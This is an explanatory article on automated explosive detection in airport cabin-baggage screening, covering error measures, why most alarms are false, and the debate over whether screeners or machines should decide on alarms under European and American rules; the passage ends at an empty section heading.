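# Automated explosive detection in airport cabin-baggage screening and the decisions of screeners

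## How cabin bags are screened and how errors are counted

Automated explosive detection in cabin-baggage screening uses software to look for possible explosive material in X-ray images of passengers' carry-on bags. The industry calls the scanner and its software together an explosive detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB). An EDSCB marks the areas of an image that may contain explosive material and raises an alarm. It cannot determine whether the material is explosive, so each alarm requires a decision about whether to search the bag or let it go. Traditionally, the screener, the security officer who inspects the X-ray images at the checkpoint, has made that decision. Newer software, the automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS), plays a roughly similar role for guns and knives.

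Screeners and machines make different mistakes. With training, screeners learn to recognise a complete bomb, or improvised explosive device (IED), rather well, but they have much more trouble with a bare explosive, which is explosive material without the other components of a bomb. An EDSCB can help with bare explosives but misses certain IEDs that only a person looking at the image will catch, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021). CASRA, the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications in Zurich, studies screeners and supplies training software for them. Its chairman, Adrian Schwaninger, has co-authored much of the experimental work with professional screeners. Because screeners and machines make different mistakes, there is a case for using both, but there is a dispute over whose judgement should count when they disagree.

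### From the belt to the passenger's hands

The passenger puts the bag on a conveyor belt, usually in a tray, and the belt carries it through an X-ray machine. The image appears on a screener's monitor beside the lane or, at some airports, in a room away from the checkpoint. The screener then either "clears" or "rejects" the bag. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that this often takes only about six seconds. Screeners sometimes reject a bag without having seen a weapon, because too many objects overlap for them to be sure that there isn't one.

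In those few seconds, screeners must search the image and decide about what they find, and they can fail at either task. Eye-tracking studies reviewed by Donnelly and colleagues found that some people never looked at the threat, while others looked straight at it and did not recognise it. The work is also tiring, and European rules require a break of at least ten minutes after about twenty minutes of continuous image inspection.

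A cleared bag goes back to its owner, and a rejected bag goes to secondary search, where a second screener tests it for traces of explosives, searches it by hand, or does both. Secondary search takes far longer than inspecting the image, so a checkpoint that rejects too many bags soon has a queue.

Hardly any of these bags contain a real threat, so screeners would get almost no practice from real threats alone. People who rarely see a target also become more likely to say there is none. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), which inserts stored images of threats into the images of real passengers' bags during normal work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that airports want TIP to show screeners targets more often, give them feedback they would otherwise never receive, and measure their performance continuously. Authorities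 and security companies also run covert tests, in which someone carries a simulated bomb or another prohibited item through the checkpoint. TIP and covert tests together raise the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2–4%. According to CASRA, 1–2% of images contain explosives, all of them simulated.

### Single-view, multi-view and CT scanners

A conventional baggage scanner moves the bag through a fan-shaped X-ray beam, and a line of detectors on the far side builds up the image as the bag passes. *Baggage scanners and their use as an imaging resource* explains that the detectors have two layers, one for low-energy and one for high-energy X-rays. The difference between the two readings gives a rough idea of the material, which the machine displays as colour. Organic materials appear orange, metals blue, and materials in between usually green. Most explosives appear orange, as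 do food and clothing, so colour can direct a screener's attention but cannot establish whether an item is an explosive.

Generations of scanner differ mainly in how many angles they offer. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019) describes three generations. Single-view machines, the standard for decades, flatten everything in the bag into one image from one angle. Multi-view machines usually show two images from directions about 90° apart, so an object seen edge-on in one may be easy to recognise in the other. Computed tomography (CT) machines measure the bag from many angles, and a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional image. The screener can rotate this image and, on most systems, step through it slice by slice.

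Automated explosive detection came to the cabin checkpoint with multi-view machines, which put a coloured frame around each suspicious area. CT machines detect explosives better and colour the suspicious material itself. The screener's job is the same on both, though a screener who moves to CT has to learn when rotating the image or viewing it in slices is worth the time. Multi-view machines are also still in use. Canada's screening authority was collecting data on one at Toronto Pearson when it described its APIDS trials in *Beyond the Checkpoint* in 2026.

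### What the software measures

An X-ray beam weakens as it passes through matter. At the energies baggage scanners use, most of the loss comes from X-rays scattering off electrons (Compton scattering) and being absorbed by atoms (the photoelectric effect). How much each process contributes depends on the energy of the beam and the atoms in its path. Separating the two contributions requires measurements at two different energies, which give two equations for two unknowns.

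The software estimates density and effective atomic number from the solution. Effective atomic number is the atomic number of an imaginary element that would weaken X-rays just as the material does. These two are the main features that detection software uses, according to Vahčič, Anderson and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre (*Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems*, 2019). They cite a count of at least eleven definitions of effective atomic number, and each manufacturer applies its own, so two approved machines can assign different values to the same object.

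In general, the software then divides the image into objects, estimates the properties of each one, and raises an alarm if they fall within the range of known explosives. CT improves these estimates because it can assign values to each small volume of the bag, whereas a flat image has only the sum of everything along the beam.

The software does not identify chemicals at any point in this process. Martz and Crawford (2009), in *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies*, a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, write that the basic reason for false alarms is that some harmless things have the same density and atomic number as explosives. Imperfect images add to the problem because the manufacturer has to widen the range to allow for measurement errors, which takes in more harmless objects. Better scanners reduce the overlap but do not eliminate it.

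### From the hold to the cabin

Airports first used automated explosive detection on hold baggage. By the late 1990s, American airports were installing CT machines for this purpose. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) describes how the machine searched the bag, because people are unreliable at visual search, and the operator judged the alarms. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States deployed about 1,500 more machines, all of them CT. In Europe, nearly all hold baggage now goes through automated detection.

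In the American hold-baggage system that Martz and Crawford describe, an officer sees the image of a bag only if the machine has alarmed on it. The other bags go straight to the aircraft. This is tolerable for hold baggage, where the concern is explosives, but harder to apply to cabin baggage, which passengers can reach during the flight, so that knives are also a threat. While the software recognised only explosives, a screener still had to inspect the image of every cabin bag, and the automated alarm supplemented that inspection.

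Cabin systems spread later. In 2018, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues were still arguing for their wide-scale use in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*. Convenience helped drive their adoption. European rules set performance standards for EDSCB, from C1 to C3, which determine what passengers may leave in their bags. A C2 machine, for example, allows laptops to stay packed. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) puts the detection rate of such machines at 75–90% of explosives and their false alarm rate at 6–20% of harmless bags.

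### Four outcomes and two rates

A bag either contains a threat or does not, and the machine or the screener either reports one or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. Reporting a threat is a hit if the bag contains one and a false alarm if it does not. Not reporting a threat is a miss if the bag contains one and a correct rejection if it does not.

The hit rate (H) is the share of bags with a threat that are reported. The false-alarm rate (FA) is the share of harmless bags that are reported. Neither rate means much alone, because both would be 100% for someone who reported every bag.

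Signal detection theory offers a way of separating ability from mere readiness to say yes. It supposes that each image leaves the observer with some amount of evidence for a threat. The evidence is noisy, so harmless bags produce one bell curve of values and bags with threats another, further to the right, and the two curves overlap. The observer picks a point on the scale and reports a threat whenever the evidence exceeds it. This point is the decision criterion. Moving it to the left (a more liberal criterion) gains hits and adds false alarms, and moving it to the right does the opposite. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity:

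d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the observer reports threats as often in harmless bags as in dangerous ones.

CASRA simulated one machine with an 86% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, and another with 60% and 5%. Their d′ values are 1.92 and 1.90, so according to signal detection theory they are about equally good at telling explosives from harmless material and differ in the criterion for raising an alarm. Choosing between them also requires weighing the harm of a missed bomb against the burden of a search, which d′ does not measure.

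For human screeners d′ has a further problem. The formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Real threats range from obvious to very hard to see, which should stretch the curve for threat bags. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested the assumption by asking 31 professional screeners to inspect some images normally and others with a greater readiness to reject. A sound measure of ability should have stayed put. Instead d′ fell when the screeners became more liberal. An alternative that allows for unequal curves held steady:

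dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

The slope s is the width of the curve for harmless bags divided by the width of the curve for threat bags. Sterchi and colleagues used 0.6 in this experiment, estimated 0.5 from a second one with 124 screeners, and recommend reporting dₐ with a slope of 0.5 alongside d′. The choice of measure can change a conclusion. Two screeners with the same pairs of rates as CASRA's machines would have equal d′, but their dₐ with a slope of 0.5 would be 1.90 for the first and 1.36 for the second. When two groups of screeners differ in how many bags they reject, it is worth checking which formula was used to claim that one group detects better than the other.

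### Why most alarms are false

Hit rates and false-alarm rates measure how often the machine alarms when a bag does or does not contain a threat. A screener looking at a red frame needs to know how likely it is that the alarm is correct. This probability is called the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on the share of bags that contain a threat as well as on the machine.

Take 10,000 bags, of which 1.5% hold simulated explosives from TIP and covert tests, the middle of CASRA's range. That is 150 bags with an explosive and 9,850 without. A machine with an 86% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate sorts them like this:

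| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated explosive | 129 | 21 | 150 |
| Harmless | 1,970 | 7,880 | 9,850 |
| Total | 2,099 | 7,901 | 10,000 |

Only 129 of the 2,099 alarms are correct, a PPV of about 6%. The PPV is low even though the machine detects six in every seven explosives. Harmless bags far outnumber bags containing explosives, and a fifth of the harmless bags trigger false alarms.

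In symbols, with p for the share of bags that hold an explosive:

PPV = p·H / (p·H + (1 − p)·FA)

The formula is easier to grasp as odds. Before the alarm, the odds that this bag holds an explosive are 150 to 9,850, or about 1 to 66. The alarm multiplies them by H/FA, which for this machine is 4.3, and that leaves odds of about 1 to 15. It follows that a higher hit rate can do very little for the PPV. A machine that found all 150 explosives and kept its false-alarm rate of 20% would reach just 7%. Cutting false alarms does much more, as the same 10,000 bags show at other settings:

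| Hit rate / false-alarm rate | d′ | Correct alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% / 20% | 1.92 | 129 | 1,970 | 6% |
| 80% / 5% | 2.49 | 120 | 493 | 20% |
| 60% / 5% | 1.90 | 90 | 493 | 15% |
| 21% / 5% | 0.84 | 32 | 493 | 6% |

The second row is close to the performance expected of newer equipment. By 2021 some multi-view machines with updated software detected more than 80% of explosives with a false alarm rate under 10%, and airports and manufacturers had told CASRA that CT might get that rate below 5%. Even in the second row, four alarms in five are false. Machines with the same PPV can also differ greatly in the protection they give. The last row is CASRA's simulation of switching on the 86/20 machine for only a quarter of the bags. Hits and false alarms fall by the same factor, so the PPV stays the same, although most of the explosives now go through without an alarm.

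Experiments tend to inflate the PPV. In CASRA's study, the PPV was .3 for the 86/20 machine and .5 for the 60/5 machine, several times the values in the table. To produce these results, roughly one test image in ten must have contained an explosive.

Suppose that one bag in a million contains a real bomb, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic. The 86/20 machine would raise about 230,000 false alarms for every correct one, and the 80/5 machine about 62,000. So practically every correct alarm a screener sees at a working checkpoint comes from a test.

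### What happens after the alarm

Airports can organise the next step in three ways. Under on-screen alarm resolution, the screener examines the machine's alarm and decides whether to clear the bag or have it searched. Under automated decision, every bag that triggers an alarm goes to secondary search, whatever the screener thinks. Under alarm-only viewing, screeners see only the images that triggered an alarm, and all other bags pass without human review.

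Airports in most countries use automated decision, according to CASRA's 2021 account. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* that some countries have kept on-screen resolution because false-alarm rates of up to 20% slow the checkpoint down if every alarm leads to a search. Alarm-only viewing is new to cabin checkpoints, since it needs software that covers guns and knives as well as explosives. In April 2026 Passenger Terminal Today reported that an APIDS made by Smiths Detection had received European certification for this use with a CT scanner.

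The arrangement affects how many threats machine and screener find between them, the joint hit rate, and this can differ a good deal from the machine's own. A little algebra shows how. Let a be the share of correct alarms that lead to a search, and b the share of the machine's misses that the screener notices unaided. Then

joint hit rate = H·a + (1 − H)·b

Automated decision sets a, the share of correct alarms that are upheld, to 1. Alarm-only viewing sets b, the share of the machine's misses that screeners find, to 0. On-screen resolution leaves both to the screener. Suppose, with invented numbers, that screeners uphold 80% of correct alarms and find half of what the machine misses. If the machine detects 86% of explosives, on-screen resolution gives a joint hit rate of 76%, which is worse than the machine alone. Automated decision gives 93% but requires searching all 2,099 alarmed bags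 in the example. Alarm-only viewing gives 69% if screeners may clear alarms and 86% if they may not.

The concern that a person could make the system worse dates back to at least 1999, when the National Research Council complained that the American aviation regulator certified equipment without its operators, and that the two together sometimes performed well below the equipment alone. Algebraically, this happens whenever the number of correct alarms the screener dismisses exceeds the number of machine misses he or she finds. The values of a and b in practice cannot be derived from a formula.

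Researchers use two further measures to describe how screeners respond to the machine. Compliance is how often a screener reports a threat when the machine alarms, and reliance is how often a screener clears a bag when the machine does not alarm. Huegli and colleagues (2022) count both true and false alarms towards compliance, and every bag without an alarm towards reliance.

A screener can have high compliance and still make many wrong decisions. In the example, a screener who judged every alarm correctly would report threats in 129 of the 2,099 alarms, a compliance of 6%, while one who obeyed every alarm would have a compliance of 100% and cause 1,970 needless searches. Low compliance is worrying only when many of the dismissed alarms were correct, so compliance has to be calculated separately for correct and false alarms. Reliance is even harder to interpret as a single figure. A perfect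 screener would clear 7,880 of the 7,901 bags that raised no alarm, or 99.7%, while one who always accepted the machine's result would clear 100%. That difference of 0.3 percentage points represents all 21 of the explosives that the machine missed.

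## Who should decide when the machine raises an alarm

On-screen alarm resolution and automated decision give different results only when the machine alarms and the screener thinks the bag is harmless. On-screen resolution then lets the bag go, while automated decision sends it to secondary search. If the screener also finds the bag suspicious, it is searched either way. Most alarms are false, so screeners see alarms on bags they think are harmless many times in a shift.

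### Which countries use which

According to Hättenschwiler and colleagues, regulators and airport operators were still discussing both options in 2018, and most countries had not yet introduced EDSCBs widely. In 2019 CASRA reported that screeners resolved alarms on screen in some countries, while in others alarmed bags went automatically to search. By 2021, according to CASRA, most countries favoured automated decision. CASRA did not name the countries in either account.

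In the United States, officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency responsible for checkpoints, resolve alarms on screen. When Albany International Airport received a CT scanner for cabin bags, TSA (2020) announced that officers could rotate the image and "often clear items without having to open a carry-on bag". Two months later, in a notice about T. F. Green airport in Rhode Island, TSA (2020) added that officers had previously opened items of concern and swabbed them for traces of explosives. The agency also liked that officers touched fewer bags during the pandemic. Both notices are publicity for a new machine, and neither reports how many alarms officers clear this way. But they show that CT moved American decisions from the search table to the screen, which is the opposite of what the Swiss researchers recommend.

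European law seems to permit either method. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in its version of February 2016, requires that all alarms be "resolved to the satisfaction of the screener". A screener can meet that requirement by looking at a monitor or by opening the bag and using a swab. The regulation refers to a separate European Commission decision for additional provisions on cabin baggage, and the Commission has since amended the regulation.

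### The case for letting screeners clear alarms

The argument for on-screen resolution is based on the low PPV. In the earlier example, four out of five alarms were false even with the better machine, so if screeners had to uphold every alarm, most of those they upheld would be false.

A trained screener can often see why an alarm is false. The software reacts only to the properties of the material, whereas a screener may recognise the object as a shoe or a book. The screener is already checking the image for guns and knives, so judging the alarm takes little extra time compared with searching the bag.

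Some of the best evidence that screeners can recognise false alarms comes from a 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, who want to stop screeners from clearing alarms. Screeners in the experiment cleared about nine in ten false alarms. One group worked with a simulated machine that had a 20% false-alarm rate, and other groups worked with machines that had a 5% rate. The joint false-alarm rates of screeners and machines were similar across these groups, because the screeners with the 20% machine cleared most of its extra alarms. Screeners also upheld correct alarms more often than false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random.

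Although CASRA favours searching alarmed bags, it calls sending 20% of all bags to secondary search impractical. A checkpoint with an older machine may face long delays unless screeners are allowed to clear alarms.

Supporters of on-screen resolution can also argue that screeners could do better if agencies gave them a fixed procedure for examining an alarm, so that they didn't rely on a quick impression. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, concluded that such a protocol could further raise screeners' detection performance with three-dimensional images. Because they studied hold baggage and described only a potential gain, their conclusion is a reason to test protocols at the checkpoint but doesn't show that they work there.

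### What the American study of checked bags adds

The TSA has a protocol of this kind for checked baggage, the on-screen alarm resolution protocol (OSARP). The National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage*, an appendix by the engineer John Garrick to a longer study, describes the process. When the software marks possible threats in a bag, the images go to an officer. At airports such as Long Beach, this officer sits in a separate location, according to TSA. The officer follows the protocol and may clear some or all of the marked items. If any remain, the bag goes to an inspection room, where other officers examine the items or test for traces of explosives. A bomb disposal team handles anything they cannot clear.

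When the machine cannot examine a bag properly, or the conveyor system loses track of it, the bag skips the officer at the monitor and goes straight to the inspection room. So even the American system automatically decides where to send bags whose images are not good enough to judge.

The Department of Homeland Security asked for the longer study, the National Research Council's *Engineering Aviation Security Environments* (2013), because false alarms were costing so much. It covers only checked-baggage screening, which the committee watched at San Francisco International Airport. The committee also heard from the TSA, manufacturers and medical-imaging specialists. The TSA estimated that each percentage point of the false-alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year. Most of this was staff time, but airports also needed space to open bags and systems to track them to the inspection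 room and back to their flights. The council added that officers resolving false alarms have less time for other security work.

The committee's account of what causes false alarms also supports having a person check the image. Some false alarms arise because the software merges several items into one object and treats it as a possible threat. A person looking at the same image may well see that the items are separate and lying side by side.

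But the study offers little evidence on whether it is safe to let officers clear alarms. The committee could not find hard data for the whole system beyond estimates of the overall false-alarm rate, although the machines could record false alarms and their causes. Garrick proposed a model that would estimate the share of bags cleared at each stage. The model assumes that no bag contains a real threat, so it can count unnecessary inspections but not bombs that officers mistakenly clear.

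Bag searches also cause different practical problems at a checkpoint. To open a checked bag, staff must divert it, keep track of it and get it onto the right aircraft, usually without its owner present. A cabin bag's owner is standing nearby and the search table is a few metres away, but a delay there holds up passengers as well as luggage.

### The case for searching every alarmed bag

The argument for automated decision starts with the difficulty of recognising a bare explosive. Screeners are trained to find a bomb's power source, triggering device, detonator and wires. A bare explosive has none of these and often looks like "a harmless organic mass", as CASRA puts it. A screener who clears a marked block as food may have no better reason than that such blocks usually are food. That assumption is correct for almost every bag, but it would also clear a bag containing a bare explosive.

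Looking at the image again does not resolve an alarm, because the alarm and the screener's opinion both depend on the same X-ray measurement, which cannot identify a chemical. In a secondary search, a trace detector can respond to the explosive itself, and the second screener can take the object out and examine it. A needless search takes minutes, whereas wrongly dismissing an alarm may put a bomb on an aircraft.

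Researchers at CASRA and the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland (FHNW) have argued increasingly firmly for automated decision. In 2018 Hättenschwiler and colleagues wrote that it "should be considered". In 2019 CASRA was still advising airports on how to train screeners who resolve alarms on screen. It said screeners should learn that some explosives are hard to tell from harmless organic material, and should send a bag to search when they cannot resolve the alarm.

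In 2022 Huegli and colleagues compared four procedures that varied whether passengers unpack their electronics and whether screeners resolve alarms on screen or send every alarmed bag to search. They recommended leaving electronics in the bag, provided the machine meets the C2 standard, and searching every bag that triggers an alarm. The time saved on unpacking may make up for some of the time spent on searches. In 2025 Huegli and colleagues again recommended searching every alarmed bag, this time partly because an alarm in the wrong place can lead a screener to miss a knife elsewhere in the image.

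Under this proposal, screeners would lose only the power to overrule an alarm. They would still inspect every image for guns, knives and bombs, and could send a bag to be searched even if the machine had not raised an alarm.

If an airport does not automate the decision, the researchers propose clearly instructing screeners to send every bag that triggers an alarm to search. In theory the result is the same, but this still relies on screeners, who could fail to follow the instruction after a long run of false alarms.

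In 2021 CASRA attached a condition to this advice: give the instruction if the PPV is below .5. At a real checkpoint the condition excludes hardly anything. Setting the PPV to .5 in the formula given earlier makes correct and false alarms equally common, so that

FA = p·H / (1 − p)

If 1.5% of bags contained explosives and the machine detected 80% of them, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1.2% for half of its alarms to be correct (a PPV of .5). CASRA's most optimistic figure for CT is "possibly below 5%". By CASRA's own rule, screeners should therefore send every alarmed bag to search, whichever of the machines it describes they are using. This includes the machine that reached a PPV of .5 in CASRA's experiment, because explosives were far more common there than at an airport.

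The researchers have a commercial connection to the subject. CASRA sells screener training, Schwaninger works at both CASRA and FHNW, and the 2025 experiment used CASRA's images and simulator. Huegli and colleagues declared no competing interests in their 2022 paper. The connection does not obviously favour automated decision, since screeners who are not allowed to clear alarms need less training in judging them. It could favour the accompanying advice that screeners keep inspecting every image, though there are good independent reasons for that advice.

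### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute depends on how often screeners dismiss correct alarms. If they rarely did, on-screen resolution would save thousands of searches at little risk. The Swiss experiments suggest that screeners dismiss roughly half of correct alarms when the explosive is hard to recognise. The American study has no comparable figure.

The two sides also weigh extra searches differently. Suppose screeners dismiss half of correct alarms and nine in ten false ones, roughly as in the 2022 experiment. In the earlier example of 10,000 bags, automated decision with the 86/20 machine would then find about 64 more simulated explosives than on-screen resolution and require about 1,840 more searches, or 28 for each additional find. With the 80/5 machine, it would find 60 more and require about 500 more searches, or roughly eight for each additional find.

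Those figures look modest because most of the explosives are tests. If only one bag in a million held a real bomb, even the 80/5 machine would require more than 100,000 extra searches for each additional bomb found. A supporter of automated decision can still think the searches worthwhile, given what a bomb does to an aircraft. But the airport has to be able to carry them out, and CASRA cites a simulation suggesting that an airport could search about 5% of bags without more staff.

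Better machines would not necessarily end the dispute, because fewer false alarms would strengthen the case for both automated decision and on-screen resolution. If CT brings false alarms below 5%, the main practical objection to searching every alarmed bag largely disappears. A larger share of alarms would also be correct, and CASRA expects that screeners would then ignore fewer of them, which would make on-screen resolution safer. The images might not become much easier to judge, however, since CASRA reports that screeners at airports with CT also seem to have trouble telling explosives from harmless organic material.

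The TSA's plans have elements of both positions. The agency's goals included having officers resolve alarms at the primary scanner and using more automation to leave them fewer decisions in the process (Chan, 2019, *Accessible Property Screening Strategy*).

False-alarm rates may not stay low once they have fallen. The National Research Council wanted fewer false alarms on checked baggage partly because this would allow machines to detect additional explosives. Each explosive added could cause more harmless objects to trigger alarms. An agency that used its better machines this way would get wider protection, but some of the false alarms would return, and it would again have to decide whether to let screeners clear them.

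## Who should decide when the machine raises no alarm

Supporters of on-screen resolution and of automated decision both assume that a screener looks at every image. In alarm-only viewing, screeners look only at images that raise an alarm. Bahic reports in *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening* that the manufacturer Nuctech describes a system in which software clears most bags, screeners review a smaller share of the images, and only a very small fraction of bags reaches manual inspection.

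### The case for leaving clearances to the machine

Manufacturers rely heavily on hold baggage as a precedent. American officers already see images of hold bags only after an alarm, and Smiths Detection writes in *Next major advance in checkpoint security* that European standards from 2015 onwards certify hold systems for the same use. Smiths, which makes scanners and an APIDS called iCMORE, considers the concept "well proven" and expects it to work equally well at the checkpoint once software can also detect weapons.

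Regulators let hold bags onto aircraft without a screener looking at them, but this is much weaker evidence about how often the software misses bombs. Real bombs are so rare that a system that misses one in five could go as many years without an incident as a system that misses one in a hundred. Hold software also has an easier job than cabin software because it doesn't have to find weapons.

Algorithms miss some threats, although Smiths also says that they "do not need breaks, get tired or make mistakes". In CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a survey of ten manufacturers, those that gave figures reported detection rates above 80%, often above 90%. Algorithms certainly don't get tired, and the report counts steady performance among their advantages. But fatigue may be less of a problem for screeners than the European limit of twenty minutes suggests. CASRA's *News & Newsletter*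 summarises a study in which officers inspected cabin-bag images for up to an hour. It suggests that 30 to 40 minutes is feasible if officers can stop when their concentration wanes.

The argument about attention is better. Canada's screening authority, CATSA, is testing alarm-only viewing because it expects officers to detect threats more consistently if they concentrate on higher-risk images. In the earlier example with the 80/5 machine, about one in 67 of all bags contains a simulated explosive, compared with one in five of the alarmed bags. People who rarely see a target become more willing to say there is none, so screeners who see only alarmed bags might dismiss fewer threats.

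They might also have more time. Suppose the explosive detection software and the APIDS each alarm on 5% of harmless bags, independently of each other. Just under 10% of harmless bags would then trigger an alarm, and the same staff could spend about a minute on each image instead of six seconds. However, Smiths presents the change partly as a way to save on staff, with savings that it says depend on centralised screening, in which screeners receive images from many lanes. An airport that uses the freed time to employ fewer screeners can't also use it to examine images for longer.

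Smiths also claims that software has outperformed image analysts in trials and that it reduces the insider threat. Smiths doesn't identify the trials, and even if software beats the average screener, the two together may still find more than the software alone. A corrupt screener does harm by letting a suspicious bag through. Taking away screeners' power to dismiss alarms would prevent some of that harm, but stopping them from looking at bags the machine has cleared would not, because the most they can do with those bags is send them to be searched.

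### What European law allows

In 2016, well before the current software arrived, the European Commission's rules already required a screener to view each image unless "auto clear software" analysed it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), which has applied since April 2023, allows an APIDS to take the screener's place only on scanners with explosive detection. The 2016 rules also let screeners resolve every alarm to their own satisfaction. For explosive alarms, the 2023 regulation limits this to scanners that airports installed before July 2023 and use without an APIDS.

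| Equipment | Who examines the image | What follows an explosive alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain X-ray | A screener, every time | Not applicable |
| EDSCB from before July 2023, no APIDS | A screener, every time | The screener may clear it if the item's identity is clear |
| Newer EDSCB, no APIDS | A screener, every time | Further screening by an additional method |
| EDSCB with APIDS | A screener or the APIDS | Further screening by an additional method |

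Screeners may still resolve alarms from the APIDS itself to their own satisfaction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended rules on cargo, vehicles and supplies but did not change the provisions on viewing cabin-bag images.

If an airport adopts alarm-only viewing under these rules, its screeners have almost no say over explosives. Bags with an explosive alarm get further screening whatever the screener thinks, and bags without any alarm never appear on the screen. The screener's judgement still counts for guns and knives, so in Europe the argument that screeners will judge alarmed images better applies mostly to weapons.

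The published regulation sets up three standards for APIDS and leaves their details to a separate decision. According to Smiths, detection requirements rise from one standard to the next, while the percentage of mandatory random alarms falls. A random alarm presumably draws a screener's attention to a bag in which the software has found nothing. Smiths expected Standard 3 to allow alarm-only viewing with 10% random alarms, on scanners that also meet C4, a forthcoming explosive detection standard.

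Random alarms at that rate would catch few of the machine's misses. The 80/5 machine misses 30 of the 150 simulated explosives in 10,000 bags. If screeners would find 15 of those by looking at every image, they would find only one or two by looking at a random tenth. Random alarms are more useful for discovering that the software fails on some common object. If one bag in a thousand held a prohibited item that the software never recognised, random alarms at a checkpoint with 20,000 bags a day would send about two of them to a screener daily. Staff would soon notice that weakness, but bombs are far too rare for anyone to discover a failure to detect them this way.

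### What the European evaluation authorises

Smiths Detection (2026) announced in April that iCMORE had "secured ECAC certification" and delivered "true alarm-only viewing". The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of 44 states, runs a laboratory programme that tests security equipment against common standards.

The list that ECAC (2026) updated on 28 July shows that two APIDS have passed, both at Standard 1. ECAC added SeeTrue's software in January for the Analogic ConneCT and Rapiscan 920CT scanners, and Smiths's own software in April for its HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX. Each result applies only to the listed configuration, which ECAC specifies down to the algorithm version and the part numbers of the trays.

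ECAC states that its evaluation is not an approval or certification, which remain the responsibility of each member state's aviation security authority. However, a product that passes is automatically eligible for EU approval and the "EU Stamp", and airports in the EU may generally install an APIDS only if it has that stamp or a pending one.

The evaluation showed that a particular version of the software, on a particular scanner, met a detection standard in the laboratory. It does not by itself authorise any airport to stop showing images to screeners. The phrase "true alarm-only viewing" is also hard to reconcile with the company's earlier account, which reserved alarm-only viewing for Standard 3 and included random alarms even there. Either the plans changed or the announcement uses the phrase loosely.

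### Where airports are using or testing it

National authorities approved APIDS before ECAC listed any. In October 2024 the Dutch counter-terrorism coordinator approved iCMORE against EU Standard 1 and additional Dutch requirements, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection’s automated detection algorithm*. The German Federal Police Technology Centre certified it for German checkpoints a year later, as Bielby reported in *Smiths Detection iCmore APIDS certified for use in German airports* (2025).

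Approval of the software doesn't mean that an airport has switched to alarm-only viewing. Frankfurt Airport now runs APIDS on more than 50 CT scanners across all its terminals. *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, an announcement by the airport's operator, Fraport, describes the software as an aid to the staff who evaluate the images and make the final decisions. It doesn't suggest that staff skip the images of bags without alarms.

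SeeTrue (2026), which sells screening software, made the clearest claim of actual use in January, when it said that airports already using its software for alarm-only viewing had seen "immediate gains in throughput and operational efficiency". It named no airport and gave no figures. In July SeeTrue (2026) announced that its software had also gained TSA certification and was running in some American lanes for pre-vetted passengers. There the software shows its results on the screener's display, and the company doesn't claim that American officers have stopped looking at bags that don't trigger an alarm.

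CATSA has so far run only preliminary tests of alarm-only viewing, using a CT scanner at its own test facility. In June 2026 it was working with Transport Canada, the government's transport department, to start an airport trial.

In February, ECAC (2026) reported plans for a concept paper on threat image projection under alarm-only viewing. The existing method needs rethinking if screeners no longer inspect most images, because they would never see a test image that triggered no alarm. If every test image came with an alarm, the method would test only whether screeners uphold alarms.

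### The case for a human look at every bag

CASRA's researchers want screeners to keep inspecting every image, mainly because people recognise some IEDs that explosive detection software misses. An APIDS could catch some of these if it could recognise bomb components by their shape, and Smiths says such software can identify blasting caps. How many it catches depends on the product and on what the standards require.

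Prohibited items can also fall outside the software's categories. Nearly all the products in CASRA's survey covered guns, knives and other sharp objects, but their coverage of other items varied. Most manufacturers said it takes hundreds if not thousands of images to train the software on a new category. A screener can be suspicious of an object without having seen anything like it, and European rules require screeners to reject or rescreen a bag if they can't tell whether it contains something prohibited. Scanners must similarly raise an alarm when something in the bag prevents them from detecting explosives, but that doesn't help with an unfamiliar weapon in a clear image.

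Scanners with the same software will also tend to miss the same object in every terminal, whereas screeners differ in experience and attention, so one may catch what another would have let through. Smiths notes that no one can change a certified algorithm without recertification, so a known weakness might persist for some time. But once a corrected version is approved, an airport can install it on every machine, which is much easier than retraining every screener. Screeners also share weaknesses, most obviously with bare explosives.

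The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, offers some support for this position but does not adopt it. ICAO's *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (2025) accepts that explosive detection systems and APIDS can run without any input from a screener. It also tells authorities to consider the limitations of equipment "for which the user must compensate". A screener who never sees the image cannot do this. The toolkit also warns that people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendation and become complacent, and that they may lose skills they no longer use every day. Complacency is a problem under both arrangements, because a screener who has learned to trust the machine may look at an unmarked image without really searching it.

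CASRA leaves open the possibility of alarm-only viewing in the future. In 2022 it wrote that combining APIDS with explosive detection might one day make human inspection unnecessary "at least for a share of the baggage". This position is more cautious than the manufacturers'.

### Why binding alarms need not mean binding clearances

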